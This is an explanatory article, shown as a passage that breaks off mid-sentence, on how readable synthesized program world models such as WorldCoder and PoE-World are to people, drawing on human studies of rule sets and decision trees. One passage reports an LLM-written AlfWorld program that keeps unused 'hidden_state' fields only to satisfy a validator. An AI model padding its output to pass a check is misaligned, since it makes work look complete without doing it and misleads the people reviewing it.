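# Readable in principle and readable in practice: how well people understand synthesized world-model programs

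## Program world models and two meanings of "readable"

A world model is an artificial agent's representation of how its environment changes. It predicts the next state of the environment from the current state and an action the agent might take. An agent with a good world model can therefore test actions in the model before taking them. Many world models are neural networks, which encode information about the environment in large arrays of numbers. A program world model encodes the same kind of information as source code, usually in Python, which the agent runs each time it needs a prediction.

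People rarely write this code themselves. Program synthesis writes a program automatically from examples, a specification or a description, and researchers have built world models from several of these. *Agent2World* (2025) defines the task as turning a written description of an environment into an executable program. Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, had a large language model (LLM) write Python to match the agent's own experience and revise it as the agent gathered more. Dainese, Merler and colleagues, in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, gave an LLM a description of each environment and ten recorded runs of at most 100 steps.

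In the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the LLM in these systems as the author of the world model, which consists of the code and the software that executes it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes WorldCoder from most LLM-based approaches, in which the LLM itself simulates the world. In WorldCoder, the LLM builds a simulation that then runs without further calls to the LLM.

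Researchers often call program world models interpretable because anyone can open the file and read it. But "interpretable" can mean either that the program's text is available to read or that people understand it when they do, and these claims need different kinds of evidence.

### The transition function and the planner

The core of a world model is its transition function, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state. It is written T: S × A → S, where S is the set of states and A the set of actions, so that s′ = T(s, a). If the outcome is partly random, a probability distribution p(s′ | s, a) replaces the single next state, but Tang and colleagues and Dainese and colleagues both assume that an action in a given state always has the same result. Both teams also synthesize a reward function, which scores each step and indicates whether the task has ended. The agent in *Learning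 Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026) starts with an empty transition function, which predicts that no action changes anything, and an LLM fills it in as the agent explores.

An example room is three squares wide and three deep. A wall (#) with a door (D) in the middle divides it from top to bottom, and a key (K) lies in the lower left corner.

```
. # .
. D .
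K # .
```

A complete or nearly complete transition function for this room fits in 14 lines. Columns (x) run from 0 on the left to 2 on the right, and rows (y) run from 0 at the top to 2 at the bottom.

```python
WALLS = {(1, 0), (1, 2)}
KEY, DOOR = (0, 2), (1, 1)
MOVES = {"up": (0, -1), "down": (0, 1), "left": (-1, 0), "right": (1, 0)}
def transition(state, action):
    x, y, has_key = state
    dx, dy = MOVES[action]
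    new = (x + dx, y + dy)
    if new in WALLS:
        return state
    if new == DOOR and not has_key:
        return state
    if new == KEY:
        has_key = True
    return (new[0], new[1], has_key)
```

Suppose the state is (0, 1, False), meaning the agent stands at (0, 1), just left of the door, without the key, and the action is "right". The table of moves gives (1, 0) for "right", so `new` is (1, 1). That square isn't in the set of walls, so the function goes on to the door test. The square is the door and `has_key` is False, so the function returns the old state, and the model predicts that the agent stays where it is. If the state were (0, 1, True), the door test and the key test would both be false, and the last line would return (1, 1, True), with the agent in the doorway.

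A planner uses such predictions to choose actions. Breadth-first search, one of the simplest planners, simulates every action from the current state in the model, then every action from each resulting state, and so on until it reaches the goal. For a trip from (0, 1) to (2, 1) without the key, it returns down, up, right, right, which takes the agent to the key, back, and through the door. The planner code in *OPINE-World* (2026), for a game from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, has the same core. It calls the transition function, passes the predicted state to the reward function, adds the action to the path, and returns the path once the reward is positive and the game has ended. Larger problems need planners that sample. When the agent has a fixed list of actions, Dainese and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores the more promising branches of the tree of moves. For continuous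 actions, they used the cross-entropy method, which draws random action sequences, keeps the best, and draws again near those.

### From code to understanding

The case for calling program world models interpretable has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The code is the thing the agent runs to make its predictions.
2. The language of the code has a defined meaning.
3. Programming languages exist for people to read and write.
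4. Therefore people can understand the model.

Tang and colleagues state the third premise explicitly, writing that the designers of programming languages meant them to be interpretable by people. They also call their agent's code for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, "human-understandable", and print it in an appendix. Dainese and colleagues describe direct prediction by an LLM as costly, slow and unreliable, and code as "precise, fast, reliable and interpretable". Later papers repeat the claim. *Code World Model* (2026) describes world rules in code as "inspectable, testable, and revisable", and *Mind-Studio* (2026), which synthesizes models of Atari games, says that its programs expose the rules behind each transition.

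The experiments in the first two papers measure how well agents and programs perform but not how interpretable the programs are, and neither paper's main text reports a test with human readers. Tang and colleagues counted how many levels their agent solved, how many actions it needed to learn (about 50 for basic Sokoban) and what the LLM cost (some 400,000 tokens, or $15). Dainese and colleagues scored each program by the share of recorded transitions it predicted correctly, giving equal weight to the next state, the reward and the signal that the episode had ended. They then compared a planner using the program with the same planner using the true environment. They also report that the programs ran four to six orders of magnitude faster than an LLM answering the same queries. Neither paper set out to study readers, so the gap is no great fault, but citing them as evidence that the programs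 are interpretable only repeats their argument.

The argument's first premise identifies an important advantage. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which may be useful without showing how the model works. A heat map of the pixels that influenced a neural network's output is a post-hoc explanation, and someone has to check that it matches the network. The text of a program world model needs no such check for its predictions, because the model makes them by running that text. If the text blocks an agent without a key at the door, the model predicts that the agent will be blocked, and changing the text changes the predictions. In *VisualPatchWorld*, a system that writes programs for simulated robot control, the main contrast Bai (2026) draws with neural models is that, after a failed prediction,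 a person or an algorithm can examine and revise the law of motion itself instead of retraining a network.

But the premise covers only how predictions are computed, and an agent does more than that. Bai's system must first turn an image into a list of objects and positions, which the transition program takes as input. Bai compared three ways of getting this list: reading the simulator's state directly, using ordinary computer-vision routines, and using a vision-language model, which recognized the objects but did not give reliable coordinates. Reading the transition program would not reveal that the coordinates were wrong. In the grid example, correct code makes a wrong prediction if a faulty sensor incorrectly reports `has_key` as True. WorldCoder avoids the problem by requiring states that already consist of discrete symbols, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

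The program's text also leaves out the planner. WorldCoder could not solve Sokoban levels with five or more boxes, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of planning rather than to a fault in the world model. In Bai's block-pushing task, plans chosen with the synthesized program alone succeeded 22% of the time. Re-scoring the most promising 30% of those plans with a full physics engine closed most of the gap to planning with the engine throughout. The program was the same with and without re-scoring, so a reader could not have told from its text which agent was using it.

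Numbers raise a different difficulty because they are hard to assess from the code even though they appear in it. Bai's method first runs short experiments to choose a qualitative form for the program, such as whether a pushed block keeps its momentum. It then tunes the constants in that form to minimize the error accumulated over several predicted steps. A reader can see each constant and calculate with it, but its value comes from the recorded data, so the code alone doesn't show whether a slightly different value would be better.

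It is also unclear which people the argument refers to, or whether it depends on human readers at all. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines a "readable world model" as an accessible and interpretable representation that coding agents can examine and reason over. The readers in that paper are LLM-based programs, which studied the source code of game and control environments and used it to write strategies that were often good. These results are evidence about how readable the code is to coding agents, but they don't directly show whether a person could do the same in a reasonable time, or at all.

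The third premise is true of languages, but little follows from it about any particular text written in them. The tax code is written in English, which exists for people to read, yet it is hard to follow. Lipton makes a similar point about models with a reputation for clarity. He argues that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, since an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) likewise notes that with enough rules, a person could not work out the decision by thought alone, however simple each rule is.

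A model is readable in principle if the complete model is available as text in a language whose meaning is defined, so that a reader with unlimited time could work out any prediction. The first two premises establish this for a program's transition function without an experiment. A model is readable in practice if a stated kind of reader can complete a stated task with the program correctly within a stated time. This is an empirical claim. For example, someone who has taken one Python course can very probably predict any single move in the grid model within two minutes, but only a trial with such people would show whether this is true.

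### Whole model, parts and learning algorithm

Lipton divided transparency into three notions that writers on interpretability still use. The strictest is simulatability, which requires that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. He grants that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks human limits keep the ambiguity within several orders of magnitude.

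Lipton also noticed that simulatability might refer to either the size of the whole model or the work needed to make one prediction. A decision tree, which is a flowchart of questions, can contain a thousand questions but use only ten for each prediction. Programs are often similar. The model that WorldCoder wrote for MiniGrid, a set of small grid games with keys and doors, has a separate branch for each kind of action, so a reader who wants to know what "drop" does can skip the code for doors. Unlike decision trees, programs can also be short but require a lot of work for one prediction. A three-line loop takes seconds to read, but following it by hand can take hours if it runs a thousand times.

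Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation in a model has an intuitive explanation. The grid program easily meets this standard because `has_key` records whether the agent holds the key, and each test corresponds to something in the room. Bai's fitted constants are harder to explain individually. A program far too long for anyone to simulate could still be decomposable, and that might be enough for someone who only needs to check the rule for doors.

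Lipton's remaining notion, algorithmic transparency, concerns the learning algorithm. For a linear model, one can prove that training converges on a unique solution. Nobody can prove anything comparable about an LLM that writes code, so a program world model may be clear even though the process that produced it is opaque. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a widely used taxonomy, treats the notions as nested, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. By Lipton's definition, a 14-line program from an LLM is a counterexample. The nesting works better if algorithmic transparency refers to the route from a model's input to its output, as *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) define it. But every program world model has that property automatically, so the term then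 means little more than readable in principle.

### Five tasks for a reader

Lipton's notions describe models, and a test of understanding needs something for a person to do. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) found no set protocol for measuring simulatability or decomposability, and used questions about a formula's output for the one and about the effect of varying a variable for the other. People who work with a world model have at least five kinds of task, which the grid program can illustrate:

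1. Predict the next state. What does "right" do at (0, 1) without the key?
2. Answer a "what if" question. What if the key lay in the doorway?
3. State a general rule. Can the agent ever reach the right-hand column without the key?
4. Find an error. Does the program differ from the real room anywhere?
5. Make a correct edit. Suppose the key breaks in the lock and the door then stays open. How should the program change?

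The trace above answers the prediction question, but the "what if" question depends on the order of the two tests, which the trace does not cover. If the key were in the doorway, the agent could never pick it up, because the function returns at the door test before it reaches the line that sets `has_key` to True. As long as the key is in its corner, the order of the tests doesn't affect any prediction, so a reader can predict every move correctly without noticing it.

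Asked about the general rule, a reader who has understood the door test will probably answer that the agent needs the key. That is true of the room but not of the program, because nothing in the code stops the agent from leaving the grid. From (0, 0), it can go up, right, right and down, around the end of the wall, and reach (2, 0) without the key. Anyone who thinks to ask about these steps can easily predict each one.

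The missing edge is also the answer to the error question, but the code alone doesn't show that it is an error. A reader who works out that "left" from (0, 0) leads to (−1, 0) has simulated the program correctly, but must also know that the room has outer walls to see that the prediction is wrong. The planner lacks this information. For a trip from (0, 0) to (2, 0) that starts without the key, breadth-first search returns the four-step path outside the room, because the proper route through the key and the door takes six steps.

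Errors of this sort also occur outside toy examples. In the final MiniGrid model that Tang and colleagues print, the function for opening doors compares the door's color with the color of whatever the agent carries. It never checks that the object is a key, so a yellow ball opens a yellow door. If the agent faces a door while carrying nothing, there is no color to compare and Python halts with an error. According to a comment in the code, another check makes sure that no wall or door stands between the agent and an item. That check loops as many times as the smaller of the horizontal and vertical distances to the item. For the square directly ahead, the smaller distance is always zero, so the check never examines anything. The agent still completed its task with this model, and a reader could likewise predict a long run of ordinary moves without coming across any of the three errors.

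A reader who does every other task correctly can still get an edit wrong. To make the key break in the lock, the obvious change is to set `has_key` to False when the agent enters the doorway. The agent then gets through, but the door test blocks its way back, because nothing in the state records that the door is open. A correct edit adds a fourth item to the state and changes the door test, the line that unpacks the state and the line that returns it. A successful edit is also weak evidence that the reader can do the other tasks, because someone who never worked out what the key is for could still fix how the program handles the edge of the room, with one extra test on `new`.

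## How long synthesized world models are, and why accuracy adds code

The 14-line grid program covers nine squares, one door and one key, and it still lacks the room's outer walls. Richer environments need more code. The synthesized world models described here run from under a hundred lines of Python to more than 4,000. Whether some of that code could be cut to save readers time depends on what it contributes to the model's predictions.

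### Two models of Montezuma's Revenge

*PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest comparison of a short and a long model. It compares two systems on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player crosses platforms, ladders and a rope and avoids a moving skull to reach a key. WorldCoder wrote one program for the game and repaired it when it failed. The researchers' own system, PoE-World, wrote hundreds of small programs and combined their predictions. Both systems started from a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames in which the player never scored, and each run had a budget of $20 for LLM calls. Separate software gave both systems the type, outline and velocity of each object on the screen, so neither worked from raw pixels.

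WorldCoder's model had fewer than 100 lines, and PoE-World's had more than 4,000. WorldCoder's model left out the rules that tie the player to platforms and ladders, so it predicted that the player could fly around the map. It also predicted that the player could fire bullets, which the game doesn't allow. PoE-World's model captured the main limits on the player's movement.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues then tested both models on 1,000 frames of random play. PoE-World correctly predicted 76% of the attributes of moving objects, such as their velocities, and WorldCoder 58%. In a rearranged version of the game, with more enemies and ladders and no new demonstration, the figures were 83% and 65%. Whole frames are harder to predict, since a single wrong attribute makes the frame wrong. In the original game, PoE-World, the longer model, got 31% of whole frames right and WorldCoder 10%.

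The difference mattered for planning. With the same planner, the agent that used PoE-World's model scored 100 points in both versions of the game, and the agent that used WorldCoder's scored 0. An agent scores only if it gets the key. The planner is partly random, so the researchers ran it three times on each world model. PoE-World's agent reached the key in 5 of 9 tries in the original game and 4 of 9 in the rearranged one, so the 100 points are not a success rate. In Pong, a simpler game, PoE-World's lead was smaller. Its agent lost by about 12 points on average and WorldCoder's by 17.

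This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the two methods differ in several other ways. PoE-World predicts probabilities, whereas WorldCoder predicts a single next state. PoE-World also takes the history of the game into account, and it can discard a small program that predicts badly without changing the others. Piriyakulkij and colleagues suggest that WorldCoder may have kept the imaginary bullets because it has no way to reduce the influence of one faulty part. A longer program from WorldCoder might have had more such faults. A cleaner test would be to remove the small programs from a single PoE-World model one at a time and record the accuracy at each length.

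### How PoE-World builds and combines its programs

"PoE" stands for "product of experts", and each expert is a small Python program. The system builds its model in a loop:

1. An LLM reads a short stretch of play, written out in words, and suggests causes for what changed. One suggested cause might be that a player touching a ladder gets a vertical velocity of −4.
2. The LLM turns each cause into a Python function that changes one attribute of one type of object under a stated condition. Ten separate modules do this for different aspects of the game, such as how objects move by themselves and how they appear or disappear.
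3. The system converts each function into a probability distribution. The value that the function sets gets most of the probability, and the alternatives share the rest. If the function's condition doesn't hold, every value is equally likely.
4. An optimizer gives each program a weight, choosing the weights that make the recorded play most probable. A penalty keeps the weights from growing too large.
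5. The system deletes every program with a weight below 0.01.
6. The agent plays, collects more data, and repeats the process.

To make a prediction, the system raises each program's probability to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁:ₜ, a₁:ₜ) ∝ ∏ᵢ pᵢ(oₜ₊₁ | o₁:ₜ, a₁:ₜ)^θᵢ

Here o₁:ₜ is everything observed so far, a₁:ₜ is the list of actions so far, pᵢ is the probability that program i gives to a possible next observation, and θᵢ is the weight of that program. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". For each attribute of each object, the system divides the products by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

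Suppose that only two programs apply to the player's horizontal velocity, and that the velocity can only be −2 (moving left) or 0 (standing still). Program A covers the "left" button and gives −2 a probability of 0.9 and 0 a probability of 0.1. Program B covers contact with a ladder and gives them 0.2 and 0.8. A has weight 1. The prediction then depends on the weight of B:

| Weight of B | Product for −2 | Product for 0 | Probability of −2 | Probability of 0 |
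|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.2^0.5 ≈ 0.402 | 0.1 × 0.8^0.5 ≈ 0.089 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.9 × 0.2² = 0.036 | 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

The model predicts that the player will move left (−2) at the lower weight on B and stand still (0) at the higher one. A makes −2 nine times as likely as 0, and B makes 0 four times as likely as −2, so the prediction changes when 4^θ exceeds 9, at a weight of about 1.58. A reader can't tell from the code of the two programs whether the weight is above or below that value.

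Adding a program can have the same effect as changing a weight. Suppose B has weight 0.5, and we add a third program, C, which gives the same probabilities as B and has weight 1.5. The probability of −2 then falls from 0.82 to 0.36, although A, B and their weights do not change.

### Reading one program and predicting from all of them

The small programs are easy to read one at a time. Piriyakulkij and colleagues print examples of about a dozen lines each. In one of them, if the action is "fire" and the player is touching a platform, the player's vertical velocity becomes −6, which starts a jump. Someone who knows a little Python could quickly explain this rule. In Lipton's terms, the model is close to decomposable, since most of its parts have a plain meaning.

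At a dozen lines each, 4,000 lines make more than 300 programs. To simulate the model by hand, even for one velocity, a reader has to find every program that applies, work out its distribution, look up its weight and multiply. Each program concerns one attribute of one type of object, so a reader interested in the player can skip the programs about the skull. Programs whose conditions don't hold don't affect the prediction either, because they multiply every alternative by the same number, but the reader still has to check those conditions.

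The grid program is easier to follow because its tests come in a fixed order. Once the wall test returns the old state, the reader can stop, because no later test can change the prediction. A product of programs has no such stopping point. On a logarithmic scale, the programs' contributions add up, so the model behaves like a weighted sum with many terms. Lipton's warning about linear models therefore applies, and a reader may understand each term without understanding the total.

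A program can also affect later frames. For a jump to the right, one printed program sets the player's vertical velocity for seven frames at once: −6, −7, −4, 0, 2, 6 and 9. The player's motion in the middle of a jump can therefore come from a program whose condition held several frames earlier, which a reader who checks only the current frame would miss.

Reading one part of a model can even suggest a rule that the whole model doesn't follow. Besides its weighted programs, PoE-World learns hard constraints that rule out impossible scenes, including four for Montezuma's Revenge. According to the comment above one of them, the player's feet "must align with the top of the platform", but the system accepts any scene that satisfies at least one of the four. Piriyakulkij and colleagues chose this because the game sometimes draws the player's body over a platform, such as when the player climbs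 down an attached ladder. A reader who took the comment literally would wrongly expect the model to forbid that scene.

Without these constraints, the agent got the key in 2 of 9 tries instead of 5 in the original game, and in 2 instead of 4 in the rearranged one. Whole-frame accuracy in the original game fell only from 31% to 30%. Nine tries are too few to measure the effect precisely, but they suggest that a few dozen lines of code may matter a good deal to a planner while hardly changing average prediction accuracy.

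Editing is hard for the same reason as prediction. If B has weight 0.5, deleting it raises the probability of −2 from 0.82 to 0.90, and the model still predicts that the player will move left. If B has weight 2, deleting it reverses the prediction. The person making the edit cannot tell from B's text which will happen. Refitting the weights afterwards may also change the influence of programs the person did not edit.

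### Lengths in other systems

Researchers seldom report how long their synthesized models are, and they measure accuracy differently from one environment to the next. *Mind-Studio* scores a model by how often it predicts the player's exact position after the agent has held one action for several frames. *PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) synthesizes models of text environments, in which an agent types commands and reads replies. It uses Token F1, which measures the word overlap between the predicted and real replies on a scale from 0 to 1.

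Bai and colleagues also adapted several earlier methods to their text environments. One of them, GGP-CWM, is a code world model that turns a game's rules into Python. In the table, "PatchWorld-Simple" is the version of their own system that relies on the program alone. Its line counts are approximate and cover the code they print, excluding blank lines.

| System | Environment | Length | Accuracy | Figures from |
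|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World | Montezuma's Revenge | over 4,000 lines | 0.76 of object attributes; 0.31 of whole frames | Piriyakulkij and colleagues |
| WorldCoder | Montezuma's Revenge | under 100 lines | 0.58 of object attributes; 0.10 of whole frames | Piriyakulkij and colleagues |
| Mind-Studio | Montezuma's Revenge | not reported; limit of 8,192 tokens | 0.49 of player positions after 8 frames | *Mind-Studio* |
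| PatchWorld-Simple | Maze | not reported; about 100 lines printed | Token F1 0.80 | Bai and colleagues |
| PatchWorld-Simple | AlfWorld (household tasks) | not reported; about 200 lines printed | Token F1 0.36 | Bai and colleagues |
| PatchWorld-Simple | ScienceWorld (school science tasks) | not reported; about 300 lines printed | Token F1 0.57 | Bai and colleagues |
| PoE-World | seven text environments | not reported | Token F1 0.63 | Bai and colleagues |
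| WorldCoder | seven text environments | not reported | Token F1 0.63 | Bai and colleagues |
| GGP-CWM | seven text environments | not reported | Token F1 0.29 | Bai and colleagues |

The accuracies can be compared only between rows that use the same measure and environment. Line counts aren't always comparable either, because a line of PDDL, a specialized language for planning problems, may cover more or less than a line of Python. Bai and colleagues mention TheoryCoder among the systems that produce models in Python or PDDL.

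Mind-Studio is the main evidence against a simple rule that longer models are more accurate. It has an LLM write one complete program in which the order of the tests determines which rule takes priority, and the programs in its planning experiments were synthesized in a single round. If a line of Python takes about ten tokens, the limit of 8,192 tokens allows about 800 lines, a fifth of PoE-World's total. In the paper's main comparison, Mind-Studio's model of Montezuma's Revenge predicted the player's exact position 48.7% of the time, while PoE-World's did so 0.3% of the time.

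That comparison covers only the actions that one LLM planner chose. When four other LLMs did the planning, PoE-World scored between 7% and 13% and Mind-Studio between 0% and 66%. On states from random play, PoE-World scored 5% and Mind-Studio 16%. The researchers had to run PoE-World without its own planner, which didn't finish in the time allowed. They also gave Mind-Studio's LLM a file describing the game's layout and conventions. An exact match after eight frames is a severe test for PoE-World, whose designers describe its predictions as approximate. With the LLM planner from the original comparison, the agent reached five of eight subgoals whichever world model it used.

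The text environments don't support the simple rule either. PoE-World's clear advantage in Montezuma's Revenge did not carry over to them. PoE-World and WorldCoder tied at 0.63 when both used the same LLM, Qwen3-Coder. With a second LLM, PoE-World led 0.65 to 0.63, and with a third it trailed 0.51 to 0.57. Without the lengths of these programs, it is unclear whether PoE-World's were again much longer.

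### What adds code

Exceptions are the most obvious source of length. Without its wall and door tests, the grid program would have 10 lines instead of 14, and the agent would walk through walls, much as WorldCoder's player flies. Adding the missing outer walls would take two more lines. The rule "the agent moves in the chosen direction" is short and often correct. Most of the remaining accuracy comes from handling the cases where it fails, and each case needs a condition and a result. A system that repairs its program after each failed prediction tends to accumulate such branches.

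New types of object add more exceptions. PoE-World's four hard constraints, for the rope, the conveyor belt, the platform and the ladder, are nearly identical and take roughly a dozen lines each. For the rope and the ladder, the code compares the horizontal centers of the player and the object. For the conveyor belt and the platform, it compares the player's feet with the object's top. Two functions that took the type of object as an input could replace all four. The line count therefore overstates the number of separate ideas in the model. Library learning is meant to remove this kind of repetition.

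Some facts that affect the next state aren't visible in the current observation, so a program has to keep track of them. For example, a single frame of Montezuma's Revenge doesn't show how long the player has been falling. Piriyakulkij and colleagues let every small program read the game's history instead of storing the length of the fall in a shared variable, since each new variable would have changed the input of every program. PatchWorld's programs store such facts in what Bai and colleagues call a belief, a record they update after each observation. The program for TextCraft, a crafting game, records which items the game has failed to supply, so it can predict that asking for them again will fail.

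The short Maze program stores the agent's position, the goal and the walls around the current square. It keeps no map, so it cannot predict the walls around the next square, even if the agent has been there before. To do that, it would need code to save the walls of each visited square and look them up.

But extra fields don't always add knowledge. The AlfWorld program has entries named for facts, hypotheses and hidden state. It creates them, copies them and restores them if they are missing, but never uses them to make a prediction. According to a comment, the program includes them to satisfy the validator, the software that checks its output. A reader who sees a field called `hidden_state` would reasonably search for a prediction that uses it and find none.

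Modeling chance also adds code. If the door in the grid room jammed one time in ten, the function would have to return two states with their probabilities, and the planner would have to consider both. The programs from Mind-Studio and PatchWorld avoid this by being deterministic. *Mind-Studio* acknowledges that its models therefore cannot represent enemies that move or reappear at random, so an action that looks safe in the model may fail in the game. PoE-World's small programs are mostly ordinary deterministic Python, and it introduces chance when it converts and combines them. This keeps the individual programs short but puts the uncertainty in the weights, where it is harder to read.

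In text environments, much of the code has nothing to do with how the environment changes. Fewer than 20 of the roughly 100 lines in the Maze program compute the effect of a move. The others mostly extract facts from the game's sentences, store them, or turn them back into sentences. The length of the file is therefore a poor guide to how hard the rules of movement are to learn.

The wording of replies also accounts for much of the error. Bai and colleagues traced 53% of the errors that remained after repair to the code that writes the predicted reply and 28% to the transition rules. The AlfWorld program answers many commands with a generic sentence. According to a comment in the code, a full version would reconstruct the real observation. Doing so would take many more lines of code to handle phrasing and few, if any, to describe the household.

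Bai and colleagues improved the wording without writing those lines. A second version of their system, PatchWorld-Residual, adds a table of replies recorded during training. If the current observation and action match an entry, the system returns the stored reply. Otherwise, it runs the program. Average Token F1 rose from 0.57 to 0.69, but the share of tasks that an agent completed with the model's help fell from 76.4% to 72.9%. The table makes the model larger and its predictions closer to the real text, but it doesn't change the transition rules that a person would read.

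## How size affects people's use of decision trees and rule sets

Few experiments have tested people on world-model programs, but researchers have tested people on decision trees and rule sets for decades. These are very simple programs that contain tests and outcomes, but no loops or stored values that change as the program runs. Experimenters can therefore vary their size without changing much else. This simplicity also limits how far the results apply to world models, which usually need more than tests and outcomes.

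### Three forms for the same rules

In a decision tree, each internal node holds a test and each leaf holds an outcome. A rule list is a sequence of if-then rules in a fixed order, and a rule applies only if every earlier rule has failed. In a rule set, as Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *Visualizing Rule Sets*, define it, each rule is independent and the order has no meaning. The rules for movement in the grid room can take all three forms. As a tree, they are:

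```
Is the next square a wall?
  yes: stay
  no:  Is it the door?
         no:  move
         yes: Does the agent have the key?
                yes: move
                no:  stay
```

As a rule list:

```
1. If the next square is a wall, stay.
2. Otherwise, if it is the door and the agent has no key, stay.
3. Otherwise, move.
```

And as a rule set:

```
- If the next square is a wall, stay.
- If it is the door and the agent has no key, stay.
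- If it is the door and the agent has the key, move.
- If it is neither a wall nor the door, move.
```

The rule list is shorter because its last line depends on the lines above it. Someone who reads only "otherwise, move" can't tell when the agent moves. Each line of the rule set is true on its own, but the set has an extra line and repeats some conditions. The Python version of the grid program works like the rule list, since each `return` ends the function.

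### Total size and path length

A full binary tree of depth d has 2^d leaves and 2^d − 1 tests, but one prediction uses only d of them. At depth 10, a prediction takes 10 of the tree's 1,023 tests. Another level would double the size of the tree and add one test to each prediction. The number of tests per prediction also depends on the tree's shape. If one branch of every test ends immediately in an outcome, a tree with 1,024 leaves becomes a long chain, much like a rule list, and its longest path has 1,023 tests, about a hundred times as many as in the full tree of the same size.

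The measure of tree size that matters depends on the question a reader is trying to answer. To predict one outcome, a reader follows one path. To find every situation in which the agent stays where it is, the reader has to check all the leaves. *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016) examines the number of leaves, the number of branches at each test, the depth of the tree, the way it is drawn, and "question depth", which is how far down the tree a question takes the reader. Many learning algorithms use only a simple count, such as the number of leaves, to measure comprehensibility. *Comprehensibility of classification trees* (2014) criticizes such measures as over-simplistic, based on earlier studies with users.

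A count of tests also ignores how hard each test is. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, synthesized programs that choose among rules of thumb for scheduling factory jobs. One program that they print has only two tests and three outcomes, but its first test is whether

1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0

The five variables describe the state of the factory. AM, for instance, is the share of available machines, and ST describes the balance of the shortest remaining operation times. If all five are 0.5, the sum is 0.235, and the program gives priority to the job with the most work remaining. If ST rises to 0.7, the sum falls to −0.133, and the reader has to calculate a second sum of the same kind. The second sum is 0.307, so the program gives priority to the job with the fewest operations remaining. This path requires two tests and ten multiplications.

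Hu and colleagues limited their programs to a depth of 4 because large programs are hard for people to understand, but they report no test of that limit with human readers in their main text. They also prove that, under their assumptions, the best program falls short of an ideal policy by at most a constant times c^d, where d is the depth and c is a number below 1, so the bound shrinks as depth increases. If c is 1/2, each extra level halves the bound but can double the number of tests in the program.

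### The cost of extra lines and new concepts

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, ran six experiments on rule sets. They wrote rules by hand about the food or medicine that imaginary aliens needed, so that participants could not answer from their own knowledge. They recruited 900 people online and analyzed the answers of 367, excluding most of the others because they failed practice questions. Excluding them probably raised the measured accuracy.

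Participants had three tasks. In simulation, they worked out a recommendation from the rules and some facts about an alien. In verification, they checked whether a given recommendation agreed with the rules. In the counterfactual task, they decided whether changing one fact changed the recommendation's correctness. For a world model, simulation corresponds to predicting an output, and the counterfactual task corresponds to answering a "what if" question.

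One pair of experiments varied the length of the rule set (2, 5 or 10 lines) and the number of terms in each outcome (2 or 5). Another pair varied the number of new concepts (1, 3 or 5). In the grid room, for example, "blocked" could be a new concept meaning "a wall, or the door when the agent has no key". The rules can either define the word once and then use it, or write out the full condition each time. The last pair varied how many times the same conditions appeared in the rules, from 2 to 5. The table gives the estimated change in how long participants took to reach a correct answer.

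| Change to the rule set | Recipes | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 s | +1.2 s |
| One more term in each outcome | +1.6 s | +2.4 s |
| One more new concept | +5.9 s | +6.0 s |
| Concepts written out instead of named | −7.9 s | −13.0 s |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +0.9 s | +1.9 s |

The effects of repetition were too small to distinguish from chance. The effect of length is less certain than the effect of new concepts. Lage and colleagues write that length had a statistically significant effect only for recipes, but their results table shows stronger evidence for medicines (p = 0.00001) than for recipes (p = 0.003).

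By these estimates, going from 2 lines to 10 adds 8 or 9 seconds, and going from one new concept to five adds about 24. The experiments' design may explain the difference. Each condition appeared three times however long the rule set was, so extra lines mostly increased the total size, giving participants more text to search. Participants needed every new concept to reach the answer, so extra concepts also lengthened the path. The comparison isn't exact, because a concept can take more effort to read than a line.

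Participants were faster when concepts were written out in the rules than when they were referred to by name. This result surprised Lage and colleagues, and it is relevant to the functions that library-learning systems invent. Definitions added one line per concept, or three lines on average. At about a second per line, the extra lines explain only part of the 8-to-13-second difference. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan.

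None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues attribute this to their instructions, which told participants to put accuracy ahead of speed, so people answered harder questions more slowly. Accuracy might still fall under a time limit or with hundreds of lines. Lage and colleagues also cite an experiment on house prices by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2017), in which people simulated longer explanations less accurately, even after many examples.

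The type of question mattered more than the length. In the experiments on length, counterfactual questions took 14 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, which is more time than eight extra lines were estimated to add. The odds of a correct answer were also lower for counterfactual questions, by about 76% for medicines and 82% for recipes. Someone who can predict what a ten-line rule set recommends may still struggle to say what would happen if one fact were different.

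### Order and layout

*Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju et al., 2016) compared rule sets with rule lists. According to Lage and colleagues' summary, people described the boundaries between outcomes faster and more accurately with rule sets. This makes sense if the hard part of a rule list is keeping track of the earlier rules that must have failed for a later rule to apply.

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, found the same difficulty among people who could program. They developed a way to approximate a complex model with a decision tree and tested it on a model that predicts diabetes risk. The resulting tree had 31 nodes (15 tests and 16 outcomes). They compared it with a smaller rule list, displayed as an if-then-else program. They asked 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning five questions about each, and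 told them to skip any question they couldn't answer in one to two minutes.

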